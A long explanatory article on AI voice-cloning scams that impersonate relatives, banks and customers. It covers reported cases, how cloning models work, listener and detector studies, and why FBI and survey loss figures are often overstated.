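# AI voice-cloning fraud against ordinary people, and the defences that work without recordings of the real speaker

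## How a cloned-voice fraud works and what a reference recording is

Voice-cloning fraud is a kind of impersonation fraud in which a criminal uses artificial intelligence to produce speech in a real person's voice, usually over the telephone, to persuade someone to hand over money or let a stranger into an account. The synthetic speech is called a voice clone. The cloned voice may be that of a relative of the person called, a bank employee, or a bank customer. Researchers have built good tools for detecting clones of presidents and performers, and the best of them compare the suspect voice with many authentic recordings of the real person. Few other people have such recordings on file with anyone who could use them in time, so their protection has to rely largely on other methods.

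### The Brightwell case

One Wednesday in July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a recent retiree who lives outside Tampa, Florida, answered her telephone and heard a young woman sobbing. The young woman said that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving and that the police had taken her phone. Brightwell had no doubt that this was her daughter, April Munroe. "I know my daughter's cry," she told the local television station WFLA, whose story appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, as *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025).

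A man then came on the line claiming to be the daughter's lawyer. He said she was in custody and needed $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying that could affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the money, put it in a box as he directed, and gave it to a driver who came to the house. FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, another local station's interview, describes the man as a "public defender" and the driver as a "legal courier".

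The callers then rang back to say that the unborn child had died and that its family would not sue if Brightwell paid another $30,000. She did not pay, because by then the real Munroe had been in touch. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, Munroe's son was with his grandmother throughout, and he realised the story was false when Munroe texted him on her lunch break. WFLA adds that a family friend rang Brightwell with her daughter on the line. Brightwell's family went to the police and appealed online for donations to replace the savings. None of the three reports, all from the days after the theft, mentions any of the money being recovered.

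The reports disagree about which number the call came from. WFLA and The Independent reported that it appeared to be Munroe's own, whereas FOX 13 reported a different number, which the caller explained by saying that Munroe's phone had been confiscated. This matters to a defender because a forged familiar number gives false reassurance where an unknown one would be a warning. Nobody has shown that the voice was a clone, though the order of events is the same either way. The family believes that the callers copied it from videos on Facebook or another site, but FOX 13 noted that detectives had not publicly confirmed any use of AI. The AI Incident Database's entry *Sharon Brightwell*, which dates the call to 9 July, describes it as an "alleged AI-enabled scam".

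### The stages, and where each defence acts

| Stage | In the Brightwell case | Defences that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Source sample: the fraudster obtains a recording of the voice | Social media videos, the family believes | Keeping recordings private |
| Clone: software turns the sample into new speech | A crying plea for help, if the voice was synthetic | Consent checks at companies that sell cloning |
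| Call: the fraudster reaches the person to be deceived | A call that Brightwell took for her daughter's | Blocking forged numbers; judging the voice, by ear or by software |
| Pressure: a story leaves no time to check | A crash, an arrest, a lawyer, secrecy towards the bank | Ringing the relative back; a code word; a second person in the room |
| Payment: the money leaves the victim | $15,000 in cash to a courier | Questions, warnings and delays at the bank or the payment machine |
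| Recovery: the victim tries to get the money back | A police report and an appeal for donations | Tracing, arrests, refund rules |

The suspected clone only cried and told a short story before a man took over in his own voice. Other calls that imitate a relative follow the same plan. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a stranger told Deborah Del Mastro of San Francisco that he had kidnapped her adult daughter, said there was someone she needed to talk to, and put a voice like her daughter's on the line. She lost about $5,000. A few seconds of distressed speech over the phone give a listener no chance to ask questions and give detection software little to measure.

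Defences at the payment stage work whether or not the voice was a clone. In Brightwell's county, a caller sent a woman named Amarillas to what he called an "automated bonds teller" and texted her a code to scan there. It was a Bitcoin machine, and a banner on it warned that anyone who had been sent such a code was most likely dealing with a scam, according to Tampa Bay 28, a local station. She put the caller on hold and rang the real sheriff's office.

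Even after a payment, a second demand like the one Brightwell received can give the police a chance to make an arrest, though that doesn't guarantee the victim will get the money back. The Tampa Free Press' *Scammer Caught Red-Handed After Fleecing 81-Year-Old Lithia Woman Out of Thousands* reports that a woman in the same county had already handed $24,000 to a courier when he arranged to collect $25,000 more the next day. Detectives gave her a package of simulated cash to hand over and arrested the man who took it.

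### Three kinds of call, two roles

Brightwell received a relative call, in which the caller poses as a family member or friend. In a false bank call, the fraudster rings a customer and poses as the bank. In a false customer call, the fraudster rings the bank and poses as the customer. The three calls differ in who is imitated and who is deceived, and they cover the situations that a family or a bank most needs to plan for. Callers can also impersonate government agencies and customer support services, according to the Florida Attorney General's alert on AI voice scams. *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the sheriff of Osceola County, also in Florida, warned of callers who had cloned a real deputy's voice to demand money.

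In a relative call, the person whose voice is copied and the person who answers are both ordinary people. Munroe, whose voice the callers are supposed to have copied, was at work and didn't know about the call. She could have protected herself only beforehand, while her mother could act only during the call.

Fraudsters who call people claiming to be from their bank often do not imitate a specific person. Most people do not know what anyone at their bank sounds like, so any calm, well-informed voice will work, and a clone adds little. WFTV's *Men arrested in Volusia County tied to nationwide scam targeting elderly victims* reports that an 85-year-old man in Deltona, Florida, lost $6,000 in cash after a caller claimed to represent his bank. The report does not mention a cloned voice.

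In a false customer call, by contrast, the fraudster needs that specific customer's voice and has to convince an employee or a piece of software. The customer loses the money and may never hear the call. This is an unauthorised payment, meaning one that leaves an account without its holder's approval. Brightwell's payment was authorised because she made it herself, even though she was deceived. Refund rules depend largely on this difference.

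### How a system copies a voice

Computers have produced speech for decades, but copying a particular person's voice used to be laborious. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe early systems that joined recorded fragments of speech, so each new voice needed a new database of recordings. They distinguish three current techniques. Text-to-speech reads out a text. Voice conversion changes one person's speech into another's voice but keeps the words. Voice cloning, in their sense, combines a text with a numerical summary of the person to be imitated. A fraudster could use either of the last two, and a victim on the telephone could not tell which.

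A short sample is now enough to clone a voice because the model does nearly all its learning before it receives the sample. Developers first train it on speech from many people. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training on over 5 million hours of speech, and the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) on 6.1 million. In the ZONOS3-Mini training, the model received a clip of one speaker and a text, and had to produce the speech in which that speaker said the text elsewhere in the same recording. By repeating this over millions of hours of speech, a model learns what speech has in common from person to person (how a sentence rises and falls, how one sound runs into the next) and how voices differ.

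The system therefore needs a new speaker's sample only to find the closest match among the voices it can produce, not to learn how to talk. In one method, separate software called a speaker encoder reduces the sample to a short list of numbers, 192 in Clark and colleagues' system. The model then speaks any text it receives in a voice that fits those numbers.

The Qwen Team advertises cloning from three seconds of speech. Clark and colleagues' model runs in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. Both teams have released their models for anyone to download, which weakens the consent check listed in the table above. That check applies to customers of a company that runs cloning as a service, but not to someone running a copy on their own machine.

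A few seconds of audio cannot capture everything about a speaker, however. Sun and colleagues point out that models trained to minimise their average error drift towards the typical voice and lose some of what is distinctive about a person, such as habits of articulation or the way they lengthen the end of a phrase. A defender who knows those habits well can listen for them.

### Seconds for the fraudster, minutes for the defender

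A reference recording is an authentic recording of the real speaker that a defender holds and can compare with a suspect voice. The same file can also be a fraudster's source sample for the clone. For example, a birthday video that a fraudster downloads from Facebook can serve as a reference recording if someone protecting the speaker has a copy, knows it is genuine and has the means to compare it with the suspect voice.

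The amount of reference audio used differs between methods, though. Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, built a detector that breaks speech into individual sounds and measures how far each one is from the real speaker's usual way of making it. They used 100 recordings of each speaker, partly because some sounds would rarely occur in a smaller set, and they list the need for a large reference set as a limitation of the method.

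For *Profiling the Voice* (2026), researchers at Wuhan University collected about 400 hours of speech by ten Chinese public figures. They made each clone from a single clip, and clips averaged about seven seconds. To help detect the clones, they built a profile of each speaker from one per cent of that person's authentic clips, or about 34 clips totalling four minutes for the average speaker. Adding this profile to a detector that had no information about the speaker cut the error rate from 21 to 11 per cent on these voices, and from 14 to 7 per cent on a set of famous English speakers.

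Almost anyone could record four minutes of speech in an evening, and for the least-recorded of the ten figures one per cent came to only three clips (the published error rates pool all the speakers, so they do not show how well three clips worked). A shortage of recordings is therefore only part of the problem for ordinary people. Somebody also has to have gathered the recordings before the call and be able to compare them with the voice while the caller is still talking. Brightwell may well have had hours of her daughter on video, but she had no means of comparing any of it with the voice on the telephone in the time the callers allowed her.

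Brightwell's only reference was her memory of her daughter's voice, as it is for anyone who gets a call that seems to come from a relative. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, found that people recognise the voices of those they know personally even as those voices vary from one occasion to the next. Most tests of whether listeners can spot clones have used strangers' voices, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that the same clones would be less convincing to someone who knew the speaker well. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment with a clone of a university professor whom the participants knew, in which they recognised the clone correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Brightwell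 probably knew her daughter's voice better than the participants knew their professor's, but she heard the voice crying, which they presumably did not, and she was certain it was her daughter.

### Same speaker, synthetic speech, right person

Defenders use three sorts of check that are easy to confuse, because each of them seems to settle who is calling.

Speaker verification measures how alike two recordings sound. A bank that uses it stores a numerical summary of the customer's voice, called a voiceprint, and compares later callers with it. The word wrongly suggests something like a fingerprint. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to wartime work at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers already knew that emotion, microphones and ordinary day-to-day variation change the picture made from a person's voice. People produce speech anew each time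 they talk, so two recordings can only match to a degree.

A match with a reference recording also doesn't show whether a human spoke. Clark and colleagues used speaker verification software to score how closely other recordings resembled a sample of a real person's voice, on a scale up to 100. Clones made from the sample scored 81.2 on average, while a second recording of the same person scored 73.8. The developers had tuned their system against the same scoring software (the clones averaged 79.8 before tuning), and on recordings from everyday settings real speakers scored slightly higher than clones, by 79.3 to 77.3. Still, on figures like these, a threshold low enough to accept the real customer on an ordinary day would also accept a great many clones. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning system, lists attempts to spoof speaker verification among the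 possible misuses in its ethics statement.

Synthetic-speech detectors are used to judge whether a person or a machine produced a voice. A general detector looks for traces of synthesis in any voice, whoever it is meant to be. A speaker-specific detector, such as those in the two experiments above, needs reference recordings of one named person. Like speaker verification, it compares the voice with those recordings, but it does so sound by sound, where clones are more likely to differ from the real voice. Neither kind identifies the caller, who may be a liar speaking naturally or someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a clone of their own voice.

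The remaining way is to check identity without relying on the voice, for instance by ringing the person on a number already in the address book or asking for a word the family has agreed on. Brightwell's family now recommends a code word. "If they can't give it to you," she told WFLA, "hang up and call them directly." This kind of check needs no recordings or software, and it works equally well against a clone and a good mimic. But someone has to think of it while a person who sounds like a loved one is crying on the phone. Neither Brightwell nor her grandson did, but Munroe happened to send a text at lunchtime.

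## Establishing that a voice was cloned and counting the losses

Brightwell's loss was the same whether the voice she heard was cloned or a live actor's, but the difference matters to anyone choosing defences for others, because a detector of synthetic speech is no use against a live actor. A bank or charity deciding which defences to fund therefore needs to know how often fraudsters clone voices and how much they take by doing so. News reports seldom establish whether a voice was cloned, and people often misread the official loss figures.

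### Four grades of evidence

A reader can grade a reported case by the best evidence that anyone has offered for cloning. From strongest to weakest, the grades are:

1. Analysed recording: somebody saved the suspect voice, and an examiner tested it and made the result known.
2. Tools or confession: police found cloning software, source samples or generated clips on a suspect's devices, or a suspect admitted using them.
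3. Police attribution: a police force or prosecutor states that the fraudsters cloned a voice but does not publish the evidence.
4. Victim's certainty: the case for cloning is that the voice "sounded just like" the person.

Detectors make mistakes, so when a recording has been analysed, it helps to know the method's false alarm rate and whether the examiner had reference recordings of the real speaker. Material from a suspect's devices can show how a whole gang worked, but not necessarily that it used a clone in a particular call.

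Calls impersonating a relative rarely get beyond the two weakest grades of evidence, because they reach private telephones and nobody records them. A victim can still improve the record by saving any voicemail and promptly writing down the words, the time and the number. The most useful detail is whether the voice gave a name before the victim did.

Grading a case starts with the earliest report that quotes the victim or the police, because later reports tend to leave out the doubts. It relies on the text rather than the headline, and on any police statement and the reasons behind it. The record includes both what the caller demanded and what the victim paid. A trial may produce better evidence years later, so the grade should include a date.

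### Six cases

In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, the Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn (2023) called himself the "intended victim" of a scam that used his son's voice. The call came in February 2020. According to KYW Newsradio's *US Senate committee hears devastating testimony from victims of AI scams*, the voice told him that his son had broken his nose, hit a pregnant woman and was in jail. A second man, posing as the public defender, wanted $9,000. The broadcaster WHIO reported that Schildhorn was to send it through a bitcoin kiosk, but his son video-called him first and showed him that his nose wasn't broken. Schildhorn paid nothing. His evidence for cloning was that the voice had his son's exact cadence, and B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation, quotes him telling the senators that AI was "the only conclusion I can come up with".

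Jennifer DeStefano's case is better documented but no better proved. In January 2023 she answered a call outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, and heard a girl sob "Mom! I messed up!" A man then threatened to drug and assault her 15-year-old daughter Brianna unless she paid $1 million, which he later cut to $50,000. *Mom, these bad men have me*, Karimi's report for CNN, describes how other people at the studio called the police and found Brianna safe in bed at a ski resort. DeStefano paid nothing. Her younger daughter also heard the voice and believed it was her sister's, but the police had not verified any use of AI.

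Two details in Karimi's account are evidence against cloning, though neither rules it out. DeStefano said Brianna is "not a wailer" and tends to hold her feelings in, so the crying was out of character. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies faked media, told CNN he knew of no software at the time that could clone a voice across such a range of emotion, though he said one might exist. His doubt is weaker evidence about a call made in 2026, after three more years of development.

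*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a Fortune article from October, reports that Deborah Del Mastro lost $5,400 in a fake kidnapping in May 2026. She wired the money to Mexico in several transfers during five hours on the phone. The headline presents the cloning as fact, as does the opening of an earlier local report, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), although police in Martinez, California, were still investigating. The only evidence in either article is Del Mastro's own account that she heard a panicking voice say "I love you, mom, I'm so sorry, I'm so scared", words that would fit almost any daughter, before a man cut it off.

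In Kolkata, a 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy and said a relative was in a private hospital and needed money. He transferred Rs 95,990, roughly $1,000, in under an hour, then reached the real Ajoy, who had not called. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026), an opinion column about the case, which was reported that August, cites no police finding or test of the audio. People know an acquaintance's voice less well than a child's, so a human impostor would have had an easier job here than in the DeStefano or Del Mastro cases.

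The only case with a finding attributed to the police is also by far the largest. In 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with people who looked and sounded like his finance chief and other colleagues. According to Arshad, the Hong Kong police found that all of them were fakes. The video strengthens that finding, because an actor who can imitate a colleague's voice cannot easily pass for that colleague on camera. But the victim was a company, so its loss does not indicate how much families lose.

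| Case | Paid | Evidence for cloning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schildhorn, Philadelphia, 2020 | Nothing; $9,000 demanded | Father recognised the voice and its cadence | Victim's certainty |
| DeStefano, Arizona, 2023 | Nothing; $1 million, then $50,000 demanded | Mother and sister recognised the voice | Victim's certainty |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | HK$200 million | Police statement; faces as well as voices | Police attribution |
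| Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | $15,000; $30,000 more demanded | Mother recognised the crying | Victim's certainty |
| Del Mastro, California, 2026 | $5,400 | Mother recognised the voice | Victim's certainty |
| Kolkata, 2026 | Rs 95,990 | Victim recognised the voice, as told in a newspaper column | Victim's certainty |

None of the six cases is supported by an analysed recording, a confession or a seized tool. The five calls to private individuals may all have involved clones, but the published evidence would be much the same if none had.

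### What live callers can do without a clone

American prosecutors have described how a gang can make phone calls posing as relatives with ordinary human voices. In an affidavit attached to the Justice Department's *Government's Motion for Detention* (2025), FBI agent Terrence Dupont described one operation, whose leader, Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia, ran call centres from houses in the Dominican Republic. The managers bought lists of elderly Americans, loaded them into telemarketing software and used internet telephony to make the calls appear to come from American numbers.

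The fraud operation divided its staff into "openers", who pretended to be grandchildren in trouble, and "closers", who pretended to be the grandchildren's lawyers. Both worked for a percentage, and a scoreboard recorded how much each person had brought in. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses.

Dupont included photographs of the openers' script. The caller claims to be the grandson and is instructed to pause for an answer, which gives the grandparent a chance to supply a name. The rest is a story about a funeral, two glasses of wine, a collision with a woman who ran a red light, and a night in jail. The caller asks for bail money and begs the grandparent to keep it between them because he is ashamed.

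Castanos Garcia and three others have since pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department announcement *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (last updated July 2026). In it, prosecutors say the callers often rang the same victim again, claiming for example that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. Brightwell's callers used the same story for their second demand. Schildhorn was also told about a pregnant woman and a public defender.

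In *Feds Bust Dominican Republic-Based Fraud Ring Targeting Grandparents in New England, Nationwide*, Othot (2025) reported for The Maine Wire, a conservative news site, that the authorities did not believe the gang had used AI to imitate relatives or disguise accents. It had hired Dominicans who spoke English with little or no accent. This is a single report from a partisan outlet, but it fits the affidavit. The investigators had the gang's phones, cloud accounts and messages, where traces of cloning would turn up, and Dupont describes people reading from a script.

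A larger gang worked from Montreal. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), a prosecutors' announcement republished by the agency, describes callers who posed as grandchildren arrested after a car crash, and others who posed as their lawyers. They told victims that a court "gag order" barred them from discussing the arrest. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $21 million across more than 40 states between summer 2021 and June 2024. When Canadian police searched the call centres on 4 June 2024, they caught many of the defendants phoning elderly people in Virginia.

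The Montreal case now has 41 defendants, including nine people charged earlier and the seven in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026). Most of the charges remain allegations, but *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (Lapierre, 2026) reported in October that one of the men, Jimmy Ylimaki, had admitted his part. Neither announcement mentions cloned voices.

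These gangs show that a stranger can pass for a grandchild, at least to some people in their eighties. That does not explain why DeStefano, a mother with a teenager at home, was so sure of what she heard. Older kidnapping hoaxes are more like her case.

People reported hearing their children's voices in fake kidnapping calls when few criminals could have cloned a private person's voice. In July 2017, *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise* (Jablon, 2017) reported that Valerie Sobel heard what she thought was her daughter Simone screaming, calling her Mom and begging for help. Sobel wired $4,000 before she learned that nobody had kidnapped Simone. *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) described a network in the United States and Mexico that had made such calls since at least 2015 and affected thousands of people.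 Kushner's *We Have Your Daughter* describes a 2015 call in Beverly Hills in which a woman heard "what sounds like my daughter hysterically crying".

Two incidents suggest how the hoax worked without a copy of anyone's voice. KERA News' *Fredericksburg Family Victims Of 'Virtual Kidnapping'* (2018) reports that Hannah Stone of Fredericksburg, Texas, heard a girl scream "mom" and asked whether Lauren was all right, which gave the caller her daughter's name. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recounts that in 2017 a US Forest Service employee who had no daughter heard screams for help and a man saying that he had the employee's daughter. The callers evidently did not know whom they had reached, so they cannot have had a sample of the right voice. Karimi notes that fake kidnappers have used generic recordings of people screaming.

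A victim's certainty about the voice, however sincere, is weak evidence that it was cloned. People who notice that the voice is wrong hang up, lose nothing and seldom make the news. Those who stay on the line are mostly sure, whether they heard a clone, an actor or a stock recording. A gang that calls a long list of numbers needs only a few such people.

The same reasoning doesn't show that clones are rare. A clone ought to convince a larger share of the people who hear it, so a gang that has one would have good reason to use it. But when there is no other evidence of cloning, a live caller is still enough to explain a case. A defence that works only against synthetic speech would not have helped the victims of the $21 million Montreal fraud.

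### The FBI's $893 million

In April 2026 the FBI published its first count of losses connected with AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, based on data from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's online service for reporting fraud. There is no earlier year to compare these totals with.

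The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* breaks the total down by type of crime, and investment fraud makes up the largest share. In its text on confidence and romance fraud, the report puts victims' claimed losses from calls that imitate a relative in distress at "over $5 million".

| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Losses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 70.7% |
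| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to firms) | $30.3 million | 3.4% |
| Confidence and romance fraud, other than distress calls | about $14 million | 1.6% |
| Distress calls imitating a relative | just over $5 million | 0.6% |
| Extortion | $2.9 million | 0.3% |
| All other listed types | $114.3 million | 12.8% |
| Not assigned to any type in the breakdown | $94.8 million | 10.6% |
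| Total | $893.3 million | 100% |

Distress calls account for a little over $5 million of the $893.3 million, or about 0.6 per cent. Quoting $893 million as the cost of cloned voices, or of cloned relatives, overstates the losses the FBI counted as distress calls by a factor of well over a hundred.

The label on the larger figure is also loose. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That would include a person who lost money on a website promising profits from an AI trading program, even if the criminals used no AI. It would also include a victim who only suspected a clone. Someone in Brightwell's position who told the FBI that the voice must have been AI would add $15,000 to the total without any further evidence.

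The $5 million also leaves out some voice-clone losses. Criminals use cloned voices to impersonate company executives and celebrities, and the FBI counts those frauds under business email compromise and investment, without reporting how much of the money involved a cloned voice. Each complaint has only one type, so a kidnapping hoax like Del Mastro's may well count as extortion. Adding all AI-related extortion losses would bring the figure to about $8 million, still under 1 per cent of the total. The complaints that the breakdown leaves unassigned might include more voice-clone losses.

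People who reported AI-related fraud to the FBI in 2025 claimed just over $5 million in losses to calls imitating a relative in distress. For comparison, the Montreal gang took about $7 million a year by the prosecutors' figures, apparently using human callers.

Other publications have blurred the distinction. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, titled *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US*, attributes to US agencies reports of "hundreds of millions" lost to such scams. AARP mentions cloned relatives beside the FBI's $893 million total for AI-enabled fraud, but omits the $5 million figure for those scams. The trade publication SecureWorld, in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, describes the romance-fraud losses as having a "confirmed AI nexus", although the FBI called it "likely".

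### One in four, one in ten

Surveys produce much larger numbers than complaints do. The best-known come from the security company McAfee, which in April 2023 had researchers question 7,054 adults online in seven countries about AI voice scams. A quarter reported some experience of one, with 10 per cent saying it had happened to them and 15 per cent saying it had happened to someone they knew. Headline writers can therefore take either "one in four" or "one in ten" from the survey.

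The lower figure is more useful, since one victim may have dozens of acquaintances who could all answer yes. But even people who said they had received a call themselves had to judge whether the voice was synthetic, which a listener on the telephone usually can't do. They were also answering a question that mentioned AI, from McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud. The question was broad enough to produce a high number without any falsification.

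The survey's result is hard to believe as it stands, because 77 per cent of the people who said they had been victims also said they had lost money. That would mean nearly 8 per cent of all the adults questioned had lost money to a cloned voice by the spring of 2023. Gallup's survey with the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad describes, estimated that 15 million American adults, or about 6 per cent, lost money to scams of every kind in 2025. The countries and periods differ, but it is unlikely that a larger share of people had already lost money to cloned voices alone than lost money to all scams in a year.

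Gallup's respondents said that AI or a deepfake was involved in 12 per cent of the scams they reported. This is a better guide than McAfee's figure because Gallup asked about scams in general and was not selling a security product. The figure still depends on what victims believed, and it includes fake videos and chat programs as well as cloned voices. Arshad points out that it may be too low, since victims do not always realise that a scammer used AI.

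### Errors in opposite directions

Under-reporting makes the official count too small. Callers tell victims to keep quiet, and many people are ashamed afterwards. Others find that reporting achieves nothing. According to AZPM (2023), a public broadcaster in Arizona, police said after DeStefano's call that there was no crime because no money had changed hands. Victims who never suspect a clone will not mention AI, so the FBI has no reason to record the fraud as AI-related. India had no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud when Seth wrote, although its government recorded 2.8 million complaints of cyber-fraud in 2025.

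Misattribution inflates the count of voice-cloning scams by including calls made by live actors. Journalists contribute to it. The Hill's *AI driving more sophisticated scams, tech scholars tell lawmakers* states as fact that a scammer used AI to mimic the voice of Schildhorn's son, which Schildhorn had only inferred. AZPM does the same with DeStefano. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, placed a video about AI grandparent scams in its story on the Montreal arrests. A victim who has read such stories may then assume that a live caller's convincing voice was cloned.

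In 2017 a story about stolen voice samples spread widely in the United States and Canada, although there were no confirmed victims. A caller would supposedly ask "Can you hear me?", record the person saying "yes", and use the recording to claim that the person had agreed to a purchase. Television stations and police departments repeated the warning, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, issued its own.

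The fact-checking site Snopes asked the Better Business Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Federation of America for evidence that anyone had lost money this way, and none could supply any. Snopes also found that people reported being targeted only after hearing about the scam in the news. The calls were real, but an official at Hiya, a caller-identification company, thought they probably came from a telemarketer's automatic dialler checking which numbers worked. In 2024 people were still reporting the calls to the Better Business Bureau, and none had reported losing money.

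Unlike in that scare, the software behind voice cloning exists and does what people fear. But in both cases, people can make many reports on the evidence of a real call and a frightening explanation for it. DeStefano now rarely speaks first when she answers an unfamiliar number, in case the caller is collecting her voice. She wondered whether someone had sampled Brianna's voice in a silent call, but she has never found out.

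Under-reporting and misattribution would cancel out only by luck. The true loss can be roughly estimated as the reported sum multiplied by the share that really involved clones, then divided by the share of clone losses that victims report as such. If half of the FBI's $5 million involved clones and victims reported a tenth of all such losses, the true figure would be $25 million. Nobody knows either share. Gallup estimates that people lost $68 billion to all scams in 2025, while people reported $20.9 billion in losses of every kind to the FBI. Those figures suggest that about three dollars in ten are reported, though the two totals cover slightly different crimes. At that rate, if every distress call in the FBI's count used a cloned voice, Americans would have lost about $16 million to cloned relatives in 2025. For the loss to reach $893 million, victims would have to be reporting less than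 one dollar in every 170.

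## Judging a voice by ear

Any count of cloned calls depends on what victims believe they heard, so it matters how well people can judge a voice. In experiments, people are good at matching voices to speakers but much worse at telling whether a human is speaking. A good clone exploits the first skill by sounding like the person it copies, so a victim like Brightwell may hear perfectly well and still be deceived.

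### The right person, or a human being

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid put the two questions to separate groups of listeners. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers from two recordings each. The listeners did not know any of the volunteers.

In the first group, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They were not told that some of the voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. The median listener also said "same" for 83 per cent of pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, but for only 4 per cent when the clone was of somebody else. For two real speakers with similar voices, the median was 11 per cent. Listeners therefore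 usually took a clone for the person it copied and rarely for anyone else.

The second group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly flagged 61 per cent of the clones (the hit rate) and wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the real voices (the false alarm rate).

On average, then, listeners asked about identity took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and listeners asked whether it was artificial said yes 61 per cent of the time. If the two groups hear alike, at least four clones in ten must have sounded both like the right person and like a machine. The call centres in Montreal and the Dominican Republic used the opposite combination, a human voice belonging to the wrong person.

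### Listeners who know that some voices are fake

Other researchers have found listeners even less able to hear the difference. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 strangers from about four minutes of speech each, then played 50 British listeners one read sentence in each real and cloned voice. The listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real recordings to be human. Their average d′ was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. This measures how well someone separates two categories, and is zero when they cannot do it at all. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent, and d′ was 0.13.

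Differences in method probably explain some of the gap between these results and Barrington and colleagues'. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, real or cloned, and all their speakers were reading aloud. Barrington and colleagues left these sounds in, and some of their speakers were answering questions in their own words.

Lavan and colleagues also ran a version with generic synthetic voices that copied nobody and sounded less convincing. Listeners in that version called 81 per cent of the real recordings human, compared with 62 per cent when the same 40 recordings were played alongside clones. Good clones had made people doubt real voices, and publicity about cloning may also make people doubt genuine calls from relatives.

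Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether a warning helps. They asked 47 Americans to mark any stretch of a clip that sounded artificial. Some had read that a malicious actor was targeting users of a social media platform, and the others had read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The warning made no reliable difference. Listeners marked 8 per cent of the running time of fully synthetic clips and 4 per cent of real ones. The first figure understates their suspicion, since marking one odd second in a ten-second clip counted as only 10 per cent. The same listeners also rated the synthetic clips clearly lower for qualities such as expressiveness, so they heard some difference but seldom marked it as artificial.

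Practice seems to help only a little. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people on older synthetic voices. The listeners spotted 73 per cent of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. In a later experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at detecting it.

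### The scam-call experiment

These experiments mostly used neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) instead used the openings of scam calls: a bank's warning of suspicious activity, a tax office call, a lottery and a television prize. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and the commercial service Play.ht produced matching versions. The 22 listeners gave the right answer about 37.5 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as reliably worse than guessing.

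It is fair to conclude that these listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, but not that they were systematically misled. The researchers counted every answer of "uncertain" as an error, and their clip-by-clip figures imply that 12 to 21 per cent of answers were "uncertain". Of the remaining answers, 42 to 47 per cent were correct, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers' own estimate of d′ was also about zero.

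The synthetic voices were also stock voices that did not imitate anyone. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a fake bank call, where the customer has no particular voice in mind, but a poor model of a call from someone posing as a relative. About four in ten listeners had some cybersecurity training, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

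| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices | Synthetic speech flagged | Real speech flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones of strangers | 61% | 33% |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, first test of clones | 50 | ElevenLabs clones of strangers | 42% | 38% |
| The same, repeat | 50 | The same clones, mixed with generic AI voices | 30% | 28% |
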